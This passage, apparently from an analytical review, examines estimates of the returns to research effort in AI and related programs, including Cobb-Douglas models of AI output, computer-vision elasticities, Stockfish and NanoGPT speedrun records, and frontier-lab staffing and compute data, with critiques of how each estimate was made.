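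### Fifty years of computing and computer scientists

Douglas and Verstyuk cover the longest period, from the 1970s to the early 2020s. They use a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard economic formula in which each input has a constant elasticity:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is AI output, K is computing capital, L is the number of people doing the work, and A is productivity, which covers everything else.

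They construct K in three steps:

1. Take US private investment in computers for each year from the national accounts.
2. Divide it by the price of computing power, to get the number of operations per second that the money bought.
3. Add this to the existing stock, after subtracting depreciation.

Nearly all of the growth in K comes from the falling price of computing power. L is the number of Americans working as computer systems analysts or computer scientists. Both measures are much broader than AI research, but this doesn't affect the model's predicted growth if AI's share of each input stays constant, because A absorbs any constant factor.

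The exponents come from industry accounts for 2017. In a competitive market, firms hire until the last worker adds as much value as their wage. With a Cobb–Douglas function, labour's share of income then equals the elasticity of output to labour. Payroll was about 80 percent of value added in US research and development services, compared with about 55 percent in the whole economy. The exponent of 0.8 is therefore the elasticity of the dollar value of research services to labour in a single year. The study assumes that it also applies to AI papers, chess ratings and image recognition, and that it was the same in 1970.

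Douglas and Verstyuk have good reason not to estimate the exponents from the AI data, because inputs respond to progress as well as causing it. When a new method works, managers hire more people to pursue it, and in a regression some of the method's success would wrongly be attributed to them. This reverse causation would also bias estimates from a trend-interaction model or a moving window. The bias could change over time, for example if investors react faster to a breakthrough now than they did in the 1980s.

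They acknowledge that the elasticity may have changed. Capital's share of US income was lower several decades ago, and if the research industry followed the same pattern, 0.2 is too high for the early years. In principle, one could estimate the elasticity in each year from that year's payroll share, but industry definitions have changed too much to construct a consistent series for the whole period.

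### How well the model fits

Because the exponents are fixed, Douglas and Verstyuk adjust only the height of each output's predicted line, not its slope. They report the following fits. The last column is calculated from R².

| Output | Observations | R² | Largest error in growth consistent with R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers per year | 26 | 0.88 | 35% |
| AI patents per year | 25 | 0.93 | 26% |
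| Chess program ratings | 22 | 0.79 | 46% |
| Index of many benchmarks | 14 | 0.73 | 52% |
| ImageNet (image classification) | 12 | 0.66 | 58% |
| Penn Treebank (text prediction) | 9 | 0.71 | 54% |

These high R² values are compatible with large errors in the growth rate. If the log of output rises in a straight line and the model predicts only half of its growth, R² is still 0.75. In such cases, R² equals 1 minus the square of the proportional error in growth. Random noise would also lower R², so the true errors could be smaller than those in the table. Even so, a good fit is weak evidence that the elasticities are right.

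Moving-window estimates aren't possible for most of the period because the data before 2000 come only once a decade, so a ten-year window would contain a single observation. The benchmark index has 14 yearly observations, enough for five ten-year windows, all of which overlap. The price of computing power comes from a table with gaps, which the study fills by assuming that the price changed by a constant percentage each year between entries. The estimates within a gap therefore can't show how the actual price varied from year to year.

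Of the 8,858 task-dataset combinations in the benchmark index, only 1,106 have ten or more results. For each day, the index averages the percentage improvements in the records broken that day, giving more weight to benchmarks with more results. It then multiplies this average by the number of records broken that day and divides the result by the number of benchmarks added over the past year.

Suppose two records fall on the same day. One improves by 10 percent on a benchmark with 30 results, and the other by 2 percent on a benchmark with 10 results. Weighted by number of results, the average improvement is 8 percent. If researchers added 400 benchmarks over the past year, the index rises by 8 × 2/400, or 0.04 percent. If they added only 200, it rises by 0.08 percent. AI progress can therefore appear to speed up when researchers create fewer benchmarks. Douglas and Verstyuk chose this design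 so that obsolete benchmarks don't slow the index's growth forever. They also describe versions that divide by the total number of benchmarks or omit the adjustment.

The growth rate of the chess measure depends on the choice of units. Douglas and Verstyuk divide ratings by 400 and treat the result as a logarithm, alongside the natural logarithms of papers and patents, so a gain of 277 rating points counts as a doubling. If a doubling instead meant twice the odds of winning, it would take only 120 points, and chess performance would double more than twice as often.

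### Benchmarks grow faster than the model predicts

Over the full period, papers and patents double about every ten years, while the benchmark measures double every 2.5 to 3 years. Papers and patents mostly lie above the model's predictions in the early years and below them in the last decade. The pattern is reversed for the benchmark measures, especially chess.

A trend interaction fitted to these data might therefore have opposite signs for different outputs. The elasticity would appear to decline for papers, which fall further and further below the prediction, and to increase for benchmarks, which rise further and further above it. Patents are harder to classify because they have grown about as fast as the benchmarks since 2012. The measured inputs make the benchmark result more striking, since growth in computer-science employment has slowed considerably since 2000 and the study's computing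 data are consistent with a slowdown in Moore's law.

Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of computing has not been constant. The revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was equivalent to 1 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2001, 3 percent in 2010 and 18 percent in 2022. They also cite research showing that the computation used to train landmark AI models doubled every 6 months between 2010 and 2022. They report that the model would fit the benchmark index better if AI's computing capital grew that fast.

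If the number of workers and productivity stay constant, the doubling time of output is the doubling time of computing divided by 0.2. Output therefore doubles every ten years when computing doubles every two years, which matches the growth of papers and patents, and every 2.5 years when computing doubles every six months, which matches the benchmarks.

This match is less convincing because it holds only if the number of computer scientists did not grow, and that number has grown faster than the US workforce. If labour grew 3 percent a year, an elasticity of 0.8 would add 2.4 percentage points to growth, and papers should have doubled every 7.4 years instead of every ten. This could be one reason the model's predictions rise too steeply for papers.

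The six-month doubling time may also be too short because it refers to individual training runs, which can grow faster than total computation if developers put more of it into a single model. Nvidia's figures imply much slower growth. A rise from 3 to 18 percent in twelve years is about 15 percent a year. Combined with the 35 percent a year from Moore's law, this means that AI computing doubles every 1.4 years and benchmark performance doubles every seven years. Most of the benchmarks' growth is still unexplained.

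With a fixed elasticity, the model cannot attribute the unexplained growth to a change in the elasticity. If it predicts growth of 10 percent a year and a benchmark grows 25 percent a year, the other 15 points appear as growth in A, even if the elasticity has risen.

### Elasticities in computer vision, 2012–2021

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, by Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, estimates elasticities from performance data. It compares individual papers, 96 on image classification and 40 on object detection. It measures each paper's contribution as the gain in the log-odds of a correct answer over the baseline models researchers used at the time. If the baseline is 80 percent accurate and the new model is 84 percent accurate, the gain is 0.27.

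The inputs are the computation used to train the model and the "human capital" of the team. To measure human capital, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to use the authors' track records to predict each paper's later citations and the quality of its journal or conference. The network compresses all the information about a team into a single number, which is the measure of its human capital.

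In the pooled data, the elasticity of progress with respect to computation is 0.145 (standard error 0.022), and with respect to human capital it is 0.278 (standard error 0.088). Doubling a team's computation is associated with 11 percent more progress, and doubling its human capital with 21 percent more.

The human-capital figure is closer to λ than to r. The regression doesn't estimate β, because it gives each period its own constant, which absorbs the effect of the existing technology level on progress. It also compares teams working at the same time. A stronger team may beat its rivals, but if every team doubled its human capital, they would probably duplicate more of each other's work, so the elasticity for the whole field could be lower. The estimate also depends on how the network scales human capital, which has no natural unit. Squaring the network's human-capital values, for example,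 would halve the elasticity.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson repeat the analysis with periods of 6, 12 and 18 months. The table shows the versions without a time trend.

| Data | Elasticity to computation (6, 12, 18 months) | Elasticity to human capital (6, 12, 18 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.10, 0.11, 0.16 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.33 |
| Object detection | 0.22, 0.25, 0.21 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.35 |
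| Pooled | 0.15, 0.13, 0.14 | 0.29, 0.25, 0.22 |

The period lengths, which the study calls "window lengths", only determine which papers share a constant. Every regression uses the full sample and estimates one elasticity for the whole decade, so these are not moving-window estimates. The table therefore shows how sensitive the estimates are to the choice of period length, not how the elasticity changed.

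Period length matters most for image classification, where the elasticity to computation rises by more than half between the shortest and longest periods. One possible reason is that technology improves within a period. The computation used by the largest image models doubled about every 8.7 months, so it quadrupled in 18 months. Papers from the end of a long period used more computation and also built on better ideas, and the regression may attribute gains from both to computation.

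The pooled estimates vary less, and part of their variation is unrelated to period length. For the pooled regression with yearly periods, the study reports 0.145 and 0.278 in one place and 0.132 and 0.245 in another. This discrepancy is about as large as most of the pooled differences in the table.

Some versions of the regression include a time trend, which is 0.032 a year in the pooled data, so teams with the same inputs made about 3 percent more progress each year. This trend changes the level of progress but leaves the elasticities the same in 2012 as in 2021, so it is not a trend interaction.

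Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson also re-estimated the models up to a million times, leaving out a few randomly chosen papers each time, and got similar results. This suggests that outliers don't drive the results, but it doesn't show whether the elasticity changed over time. Each random subsample still covers the whole decade, so even a large change in the elasticity would average out in nearly the same way every time.

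One could test for change by splitting the pooled sample into an early and a late half. Each half's standard error would be about 1.4 times that of the full sample, and the standard error of the difference would be twice that of the full sample, or about 0.18 for human capital. The human capital elasticity would have to change by 0.34 to be significant at the 5 percent level, which is more than the estimate of the elasticity. It could have fallen from 0.4 to 0.15 over the decade without the change being significant. For computation, the threshold is 0.09, or about 60 percent of the estimate.

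### Competing explanations for the faster growth of benchmarks

Deep learning may have changed the elasticities. The computer-vision results imply that a company should spend 29 to 44 percent of its research budget on computation, whereas capital's share in most US science and engineering is below 20 percent. If AI research used to resemble other research, its elasticity to computation has probably risen relative to its elasticity to labour.

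We can put these shares into Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, although the two studies measure different things. The formula requires the elasticities to add up to 1, but they add up to about 0.4 in the vision data. The table below shows how long benchmark performance would take to double under different assumptions if labour and productivity stayed constant. The observed doubling time is 2.5 to 3 years.

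| AI computing doubles every | Elasticity to computing | Elasticity to labour | Benchmarks double every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 years |
| 1.4 years (adjusted for Nvidia's growth) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 7 years |
| 6 months (landmark training runs) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 years |
| 1.4 years | 0.44 | 0.56 | 3.2 years |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.5 years |

The last three rows all come close to the observed figure. In the first, the elasticities never changed and computing grew faster. In the other two, the elasticity to labour fell from 0.8 to 0.56 or 0.2, even though benchmark progress sped up. I find the last row implausible because its computing share of 0.8 is far above the range that the vision data imply, but the row with 0.44 is within that range.

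A rise in the elasticity to labour would also fit the records if the two elasticities did not have to add up to 1. With computing doubling every two years and labour growing 5 percent a year, an elasticity to labour of 3.6 would make benchmarks double every 2.8 years. That seems too high, but a smaller rise combined with faster growth in computing would have the same effect.

Research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it, doesn't resolve this. Douglas and Verstyuk cite exponents of 0.05 to 0.15 for most models and consider these similar to their own 0.2. But with an exponent of 0.1, benchmarks would double only every five years even if computing doubled every six months, so something else would have to explain half of their growth. The exponents also describe only how one kind of model improves with more computation, and leave out the new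 kinds of model that researchers invent.

To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how much computing power AI researchers used each year. Douglas and Verstyuk say that how to estimate this better is an important open question.

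## Single programs with detailed records

Whole fields rarely have good yearly figures for research effort, but a few individual programs do, because their contributors work in public. Two of the best documented are the chess engine Stockfish and the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

A single program is measured on the same benchmark throughout, so changing benchmarks can't cause drift, and the measurements can be very precise. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, a 2020 announcement, reports a 60,000-game match that measured the effect of one change to within about 2 Elo points. That is roughly 1.5 percent of efficiency, compared with the 20 percent noise assumed in the earlier moving-window examples. With this precision and a new measurement every two or three weeks, measurement error would hardly matter even in a one-year window.

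Luck in research is a bigger problem, because a lucky month raises performance permanently. Precision then depends on how many years the record covers, however often performance is measured. Frequent data still help, because effort also varies from month to month. If progress is faster in busy months than in quiet ones, a monthly record shows this in many small comparisons that yearly totals would average away.

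### Stockfish, 2013 to 2024

Volunteers propose changes to Stockfish and test them on Fishtest, a platform that plays test games on many computers. Erdil and colleagues measure research effort by the number of tests completed per day, and output by 255 estimates of Stockfish's strength.

Their formula for converting Elo points into computation saved, exp(ΔE/143), is based on measurements of faster code. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of test results, making the program 1 percent faster adds 1.43 points in games with about a minute per player. The formula therefore treats a gain of 1.43 points as a 1 percent gain in efficiency.

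The page recommends this rule only for speedups below about 5 percent, but the estimate of r applies it to gains of hundreds of points. In an older match on the same page, eight times as much thinking time added 218 points, which the formula would convert to a speedup of only 4.6 times. Because r is inversely proportional to the constant in the formula, replacing 143 with 105, the value that fits the match, would raise r from 0.83 to 1.13. In ten-second games, a 1 percent speedup adds 2.10 points, which implies a constant of 210 and would lower r to 0.56. The choice of constant alone can therefore determine whether r is above or below 1.

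Erdil and colleagues fit a version of the Jones law that includes random luck, using maximum likelihood:

1. Choose trial values for λ, β and θ, and for the size and shape of the noise.
2. For each interval between two strength measurements, add up R^λ over the days. Multiplying by β × θ gives the expected increase in A^β.
3. Calculate how probable the actual increase was, given this expectation and the noise.
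4. Multiply the probabilities for all intervals, and adjust the trial values until the product is as large as possible.

The best fit gives λ = 0.39 (standard error 0.08), β = 0.48 (0.07) and r = 0.83 (0.15). An approximate 95 percent interval for r runs from 0.53 to 1.12, so r could be above or below 1. The fit can separate λ from β because effort and efficiency are much less correlated here than in the data for the US economy.

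To test whether effort matters, they refit the model with λ set to zero, so that progress arrives at the same rate however many tests people run. They rejected this version (p = 0.004). They also fit both versions to the first 80 percent of the record and used them to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the version with effort, which they regard as only a slight advantage.

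Reverse causation is a risk here too, because volunteers may run more tests when the program looks promising. Correcting for this would require a variable that affects progress only through effort, and Erdil and colleagues could not find one. The number of tests is also an imperfect measure of effort. Smaller improvements take more games to detect, and the Stockfish developers report that Fishtest can now use tens of thousands of processor cores. If the average test has become larger, effort has grown faster than the number of tests, and r is lower than estimated.

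### Why dividing growth rates gives 2.4

The ratio is 2.4 because efficiency grew 55 percent a year and tests grew 23 percent. With an r of 0.83, that growth in tests can sustain efficiency growth of only 19 percent a year in the long run. The fitted model therefore implies that Stockfish was still in an early phase of unusually fast progress.

We can see how long this phase lasts by leaving out the noise and letting effort grow steadily. If efficiency grows by an average of 55 percent a year over eleven years, the fitted λ and β imply that it grows by about 190 percent a year at the start and about 28 percent by the end. Even in the last year, the ratio of growth rates would be 1.2, about one and a half times r. Ratios calculated over a moving window would therefore fall steeply even though λ, β and r stayed constant.

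### The choice of noise

The estimate also depends on how the model treats luck. In one version that Erdil and colleagues describe, each unit of effort has its own luck, so good and bad luck partly cancel when many people work at once. In another, all the effort at a given moment shares the same luck.

Suppose λ is 0.39 and the noise follows a normal distribution. Doubling effort raises expected progress by 31 percent in both versions. It raises the spread of outcomes by 31 percent if luck is shared, but by only 15 percent if luck is independent. With independent luck, periods of high effort are therefore more informative than periods of low effort, and the fit gives them more weight. Erdil and colleagues report that this seemingly small difference substantially affects their estimates of λ, β and r.

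For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues chose a third version, in which the noise in percentage growth also shrinks as the program improves. It allows occasional large upward jumps, which would be almost impossible under a normal distribution. For example, if ten updates add 5 points each and an eleventh adds 90, the average is 12.7 points. A model with normal noise uses that average as its estimate of typical progress, while a model that allows jumps can attribute the eleventh update mostly to luck. Erdil and colleagues warn that leaving out jumps can bias the estimates. If a large jump comes late in the record, leaving it out of the model probably makes returns appear to diminish less than they do.

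The standard error of 0.15 assumes that the chosen noise is right, so the full uncertainty about r is larger.

### The 2020 jump

Until August 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions using rules written by chess experts. Its developers then added NNUE, a small neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. This change added about 90 Elo points, more than an average year's progress. Further tuning had increased the gain over the previous release by the time Stockfish 12 came out in September. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put the total gain at about 130 points, while the developers measured 174 to 217 in tournaments between releases, depending on the opening positions.

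The Erdil paper does not estimate r separately for the years before and after the jump, either in its main text or in its appendices. Its only sample split is the 80/20 test described above, and Erdil et al. chose the dividing line so that the jump fell in the first part. If the jump had fallen in the second part, the comparison would have depended mainly on which version happened to allow for larger jumps.

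The strength of successive releases gives a rough idea of how estimates would differ between windows. The first three rows below use one of the developers' tournaments, and the last adds up the maximum gains announced for Stockfish 16, 17, 18 and 19. The ratios use the 143-point formula and assume that effort grew by 23 percent every year.

| Window | Releases | Elo points per year | Efficiency growth divided by effort growth |
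|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump: January 2016 to January 2020 | 7 to 11 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Across the jump: January 2018 to April 2022 | 9 to 15 | 115 | 3.5 |
| Just after the jump: September 2020 to April 2022 | 12 to 15 | 137 | 4.2 |
| Later: April 2022 to September 2026 | 15 to 19 | up to 42 | up to 1.3 |

The ratio roughly doubles when the window includes the jump and later falls below its starting value. The third row is the most surprising because its window starts after the first neural-network release and so excludes the jump. The new method seems to have made fairly easy improvements available for about two years. A temporary change in the elasticity would fit this pattern, but so would a burst of effort, since the 23 percent figure is an average over the whole record.

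Some of the relevant effort also took place outside the Stockfish project. Programmers first developed NNUE for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and the Stockfish developers credit a collaboration with another chess project, Leela Chess Zero, for part of the progress in version 14. Fishtest does not count the work those communities did before Stockfish adopted their ideas.

The later decline may be partly an artefact of Elo ratings. The developers also measured efficiency directly, by giving Stockfish 14 more time until it played as well as Stockfish 17. It needed about 6 times as much time in short games and 16 times as much in longer ones. The formula gives a factor of only about 3 for the 164 Elo points between the two versions in one set of games. Over the three years between these releases, the direct measurements imply that the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth was about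 2.4 in short games and 3.8 in longer ones, compared with 1.6 from the formula.

The evidence is mixed on whether an Elo point represented the same amount of computation before and after 2020. In the developers' tournament, 20 percent more time added about 38 points for Stockfish 7 but only 25 for Stockfish 15. However, a newer version of Stockfish's *Useful data* reports matches in which each release played against itself, with one side given 20 percent more time. The gain averaged 34 points for the releases before the jump and 30 for those after it, a difference within the margin of error.

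Fitting the Jones law separately to each half of the record would be better than comparing ratios, but the estimates would be imprecise. If each half contained half of the information, its estimate of r would have a standard error of about 0.21. The two estimates would have to be about 0.6 apart to differ significantly, so a fall from 1.1 to 0.6 would not be enough. The standard errors would actually be larger than this, because effort and efficiency vary less within half of the record than across all of it. Stockfish's data can support shorter windows than yearly benchmark scores can, but five years is still too short to detect a moderate change in r.

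### Four fields with one growth rate each

Erdil and colleagues also estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that check whether a logical formula can be true) and linear programming (finding the best plan under linear constraints). They have only one average growth rate of efficiency for each field, and they measure effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers.

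A single growth rate can't determine both λ and β, so the estimate uses Bayesian inference, which combines data with a prior, a starting distribution of plausible values. The prior for r is wide, with a median of 1 and 90 percent of its probability between 0.027 and 37.5. The growth rate narrows this range considerably.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Period | Median r | 90% interval | Ratio of growth rates |
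|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1. The evidence for SAT solvers is especially thin because Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time indirectly. They combined another paper's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

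These estimates can't show whether r changed, because each field has only one growth rate. Comparing the rows can't show it either, because they cover different fields. SAT solvers have a higher r and an earlier starting date than computer vision, but that isn't evidence that r declined over time. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the research, gives the Stockfish estimate more weight than these four because Stockfish has the best data.

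### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, which started in May 2024, contestants try to cut the time it takes to train a language model to a fixed level of accuracy in predicting text. They started from a design with 124 million parameters. Everyone uses the same eight graphics processors, so faster training reflects better methods. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

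In a later study, from July 2026, METR estimated how much human labour the records had required. Two prolific contributors estimated in interviews that six of their records had taken 142 hours in total. Those six records added up to a 9.8 percent improvement, so each 1 percent took about 14 hours. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion. The model's estimates averaged 10 hours per 1 percent, but they tended to be too low for the six records from the interviews. Multiplying by a correction factor of 1.58 gives 16 hours per 1 percent, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

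The correction factor is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 1.07 to 2.62. That alone means the cost could be anywhere from $1,600 to $3,900 per 1 percent improvement. The cost varies far more between individual records. One of the six took 5 hours for a 1.3 percent improvement and another took 16 hours for 0.3 percent, a fourteenfold difference in cost per 1 percent.

### Has the cost of an improvement risen?

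A 1 percent improvement cost about $200 of labour up to about the 19th record, in January 2025, and has cost about $2,500 since. The cost has shown no clear upward trend since that increase, while the training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5.

The early rise mostly reflects a change in where the ideas came from. METR found that only one of the first 20 records introduced an invention, while most of the others imported or adapted known techniques. About a third of the later records were inventions. By the language model's estimates, each 1 percent of improvement took about eight times as much work when it came from an invention as when it came from an imported technique. The early records took little work partly because other researchers had already developed the techniques, and the estimate doesn't count their hours.

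A window that spans this change would give a misleading result. If λ is 1, the labour needed for each 1 percent improvement is proportional to A^β. Comparing the early stretch with the later one, which needed more labour per 1 percent, then gives a β of about 1.5 and an r of about 0.7. But within the later stretch, efficiency doubled while the labour needed per 1 percent stayed roughly constant, so METR infers that β is close to zero, which would make r extremely high.

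METR expects that the effort needed for each improvement would rise over a wider range, and the flat stretch, which contains about 63 records, is weak evidence. If the hours and improvements vary as much from record to record as the available figures suggest, comparing the first half of the stretch with the second estimates β with a standard error of about 0.5. A true β of 0.5, which implies an r of 2, would be easy to miss, and even a β of 1 would be hard to rule out. This calculation leaves out any errors in the language model's judgements that changed over time.

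A constant cost per improvement can also look like a rising elasticity if one measures effort by cumulative spending. When the total was $50,000, adding 1 percent meant spending $500, which bought an improvement of 0.2 percent. At $250,000, adding 1 percent means spending $2,500, which buys an improvement of 1 percent. The elasticity to cumulative effort has risen from 0.2 to 1, although a 1 percent improvement still costs $2,500.

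The interviews suggest one reason the effort required stayed stable. The contributors said that good ideas were becoming scarcer but their own tools and intuitions were improving, and that the two effects roughly balanced. Counting hours can't separate these effects, and β could rise once contributors run out of ways to work faster.

The estimates probably also miss some labour. One contributor reported about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion over a year, which METR did not assign to any record. That equals 30 percent of the estimated 1,650 hours for the entire speedrun. The estimates also leave out people who tried but never set a record. METR doubts that this omits much labour, because ten of the 38 contributors account for 90 percent of the total speedup. Computing costs are also missing, but the two contributors spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records.

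### How far chess and speedruns resemble AI research

Both projects have a fixed goal and cheap tests. A speedrun attempt takes less than two minutes, although contestants need to average many runs. At the frontier, METR notes, a company may have to spend millions of dollars on computation before it can tell whether a new training method is valuable. Experiments therefore make up much more of the research input at frontier laboratories, so an estimate from these projects based on labour alone would be a poor guide to research there.

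The speedrun's subject is closer to frontier research. Its contestants invented Muon, an improved algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which developers later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But many tricks that save a few seconds on a small model may be useless on large ones, and the speedrun can't measure the extra benefit of methods that work better in larger models. It also covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a language model.

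Stockfish is further from AI research than computer vision or reinforcement learning, but its measure of output is more relevant to self-improving AI. That measure tracks the computation needed to run the program, while the computer-vision estimate uses the computation needed for training and the reinforcement-learning estimate uses the amount of experience a system needs. Epoch AI considers the Stockfish result weak evidence against accelerating progress, if AI research resembles work on chess engines.

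The two projects also differ in the size of their single improvements. Since the 19th record, no speedrun record has improved the time by more than 8 percent, while one idea from another game nearly doubled Stockfish's efficiency on the formula's scale. Frontier AI research has had both steady tuning and occasional new methods, such as the transformer. Data from a short period of steady tuning may therefore give a precise estimate of returns within one approach but miss the rare changes of method that could matter most for the long-run elasticity.

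## Evidence from frontier labs, 2020 to 2026

Frontier AI labs publish little about their research effort, and outsiders can reconstruct their staff numbers and computing budgets for only a few years. This record is too short for trend-interaction models or moving-window estimates, so most estimates of r for these labs divide one average growth rate by another.

### Threefold progress divided by threefold effort

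Cunningham and colleagues assume that the technology level and research effort both triple every year. Each has a log growth rate of ln 3, so r, the ratio of the two growth rates, is 1.

The effort figure combines people and computation. Staff at frontier labs has grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. Effort grows at the average of these rates, weighted by spending. Outsiders don't know the weights, but the choice of weights makes little difference if both inputs grow about threefold.

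The progress figure is more of a problem because published estimates differ so much. The table below combines the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite with one from Ho and colleagues, who averaged over three families of models. The values of r are calculated from the growth rates.

| Growth of technology level per year | What the estimate covers | r if effort triples each year | r if effort doubles each year |
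|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, at the scale of frontier models | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 6-fold | Capability index | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The highest value is four times the lowest. If r had halved since 2020, forecasts of self-improving AI would look completely different, but the change would be no larger than the gap between the threefold and tenfold estimates of progress. (The last column is appropriate only if researchers are the sole input. If staff doubles each year, chips grow 3.3-fold and staff takes a third of the budget, effort grows 2.8-fold and r is 1.07 with threefold progress.)

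Some of this disagreement would cancel out in a comparison over time. If a method always underestimates growth by half, a fall in r from 1.2 to 0.9 appears as a fall from 0.6 to 0.45, which is still a 25% decline. But this works only if the same method covers both periods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the threefold figure, which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. The tenfold figure dates from 2026 and covers all stages of development. Using the older figure for the early years and the newer one for recent years would make r appear to double purely because the definition of progress had changed.

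Even a single method is too imprecise to detect any but a large change in r. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If we had an equally precise estimate for each of two periods and knew the growth of effort exactly, r would still have to rise or fall by a factor of about 2.3 for the change to be statistically significant. But each period would contain less data than the full record, so the threshold would be higher.

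The numerator and denominator also come from different years. Progress is an average over 2012 to 2023, but the staff figures start in 2022. If labs hired more slowly before 2022, r was above 1 then. Cunningham and colleagues consider the ratio a reasonable benchmark because progress had been steady, but they don't expect it to hold if AI starts to speed up its own development.

### Choosing which years to use

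Tadepalli's efficiency returns of 1.07 are almost the same but come from different data. Effort growth is the growth of lab staff, 0.86 log points a year. Efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates, and the last column shows r using each estimate alone.

| What became more efficient | Period | Weight | Growth per year, in logs | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running open models at a fixed score on a science test | 2024–2025 | 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
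| Pretraining language models | 2012–2023 | 1/6 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training image classifiers | 2012–2022 | 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Pretraining, counting only innovations that help equally at every scale | 2012–2023 | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The difference between the top two rows, 1.15 and 1.36, is weak evidence that r rose. One row concerns running models and the other training them, and the 90 percent interval for the newer figure implies an r anywhere from 0.5 to 2.2. Both rows also use staff growth since late 2022, although the pretraining data end in 2023. Tadepalli acknowledges that the periods don't match.

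The estimate of r also depends on how effort is measured. Including the computation used for experiments raises effort growth to 1.15 and lowers r to 0.8. Using the number of research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector, which has grown only about 23 percent a year, would raise r to 4.4. Tadepalli uses lab staff because his model is about AI replacing researchers, and he treats 1.15 as the upper end of the plausible range for effort growth.

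Tadepalli's estimate of capability returns depends on which years he uses. He bases it on the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. METR finds that this length doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 but every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the faster rate because it better represents the years in which labs have applied frontier AI to research. This gives capability returns of 3.45, while the slower rate would give 2.3.

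Both calculations use the same figure for staff growth, so the difference between their results isn't evidence that returns rose after 2023. To compare the two periods, we would need to know how fast labs hired between 2019 and 2022. If hiring was slower in those years by the same proportion as progress was, returns didn't change.

### Replacing researchers with computation

The longest set of lab data is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu. It has 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity of substitution that Whitfill and Wu estimate, σ, is the percentage by which a lab raises its ratio of computation to researchers when wages rise by one percent relative to the price of computation:

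ln(computation / researchers) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of computation)

If σ is above 1, labs can readily replace researchers with computation, and vice versa. If σ is near zero, they need both in nearly fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve little without extra computation.

Whitfill and Wu also estimate a version in which the input is the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its best model. As models grow, each experiment needs more computation, so a lab can run fewer of them with the same total. The regression therefore adds the log of training computation.

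σ affects whether the elasticity to headcount can change, although it is not the same parameter as r. In a lab that minimises its costs, the elasticity of total research effort to labour equals labour's share of research spending. Suppose labour and computation each take half of the budget, and the price of computation then halves relative to wages. If σ is 2.58, the lab buys so much more computation that labour's share falls to 25 percent. If σ is zero, labour's share rises to 67 percent. The elasticity to headcount could halve or rise by a third while the elasticity to combined effort stayed constant.

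Whitfill and Wu repeat their estimates on parts of the data and with other ways of measuring prices. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data | Observations | σ, computation as input | σ, near-frontier experiments as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| All years, adjusted price of computation | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

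Dropping the years before 2020 lowers the computation estimate by 1.1 and doubles its standard error. The drop is only about 1.6 times the standard error of the later estimate, whose 95 percent interval runs from 0.2 to 2.8. This is weak evidence that labs found it harder to replace researchers with computation, although a moving-window plot would give that impression. The interval is probably too narrow, because the standard errors are clustered by company, and clustering is unreliable with only four companies.

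Changing how computing prices are calculated has an even larger effect, moving the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but I don't think that is right for this row, because their theory treats values above and below 1 as opposite cases.

The underlying data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed that it was a third of training computation at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computation that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, which would make research computation nine times training computation. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the estimate of σ if it changed over the years, but not if it stayed the same,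 because each company has its own constant in the regression.

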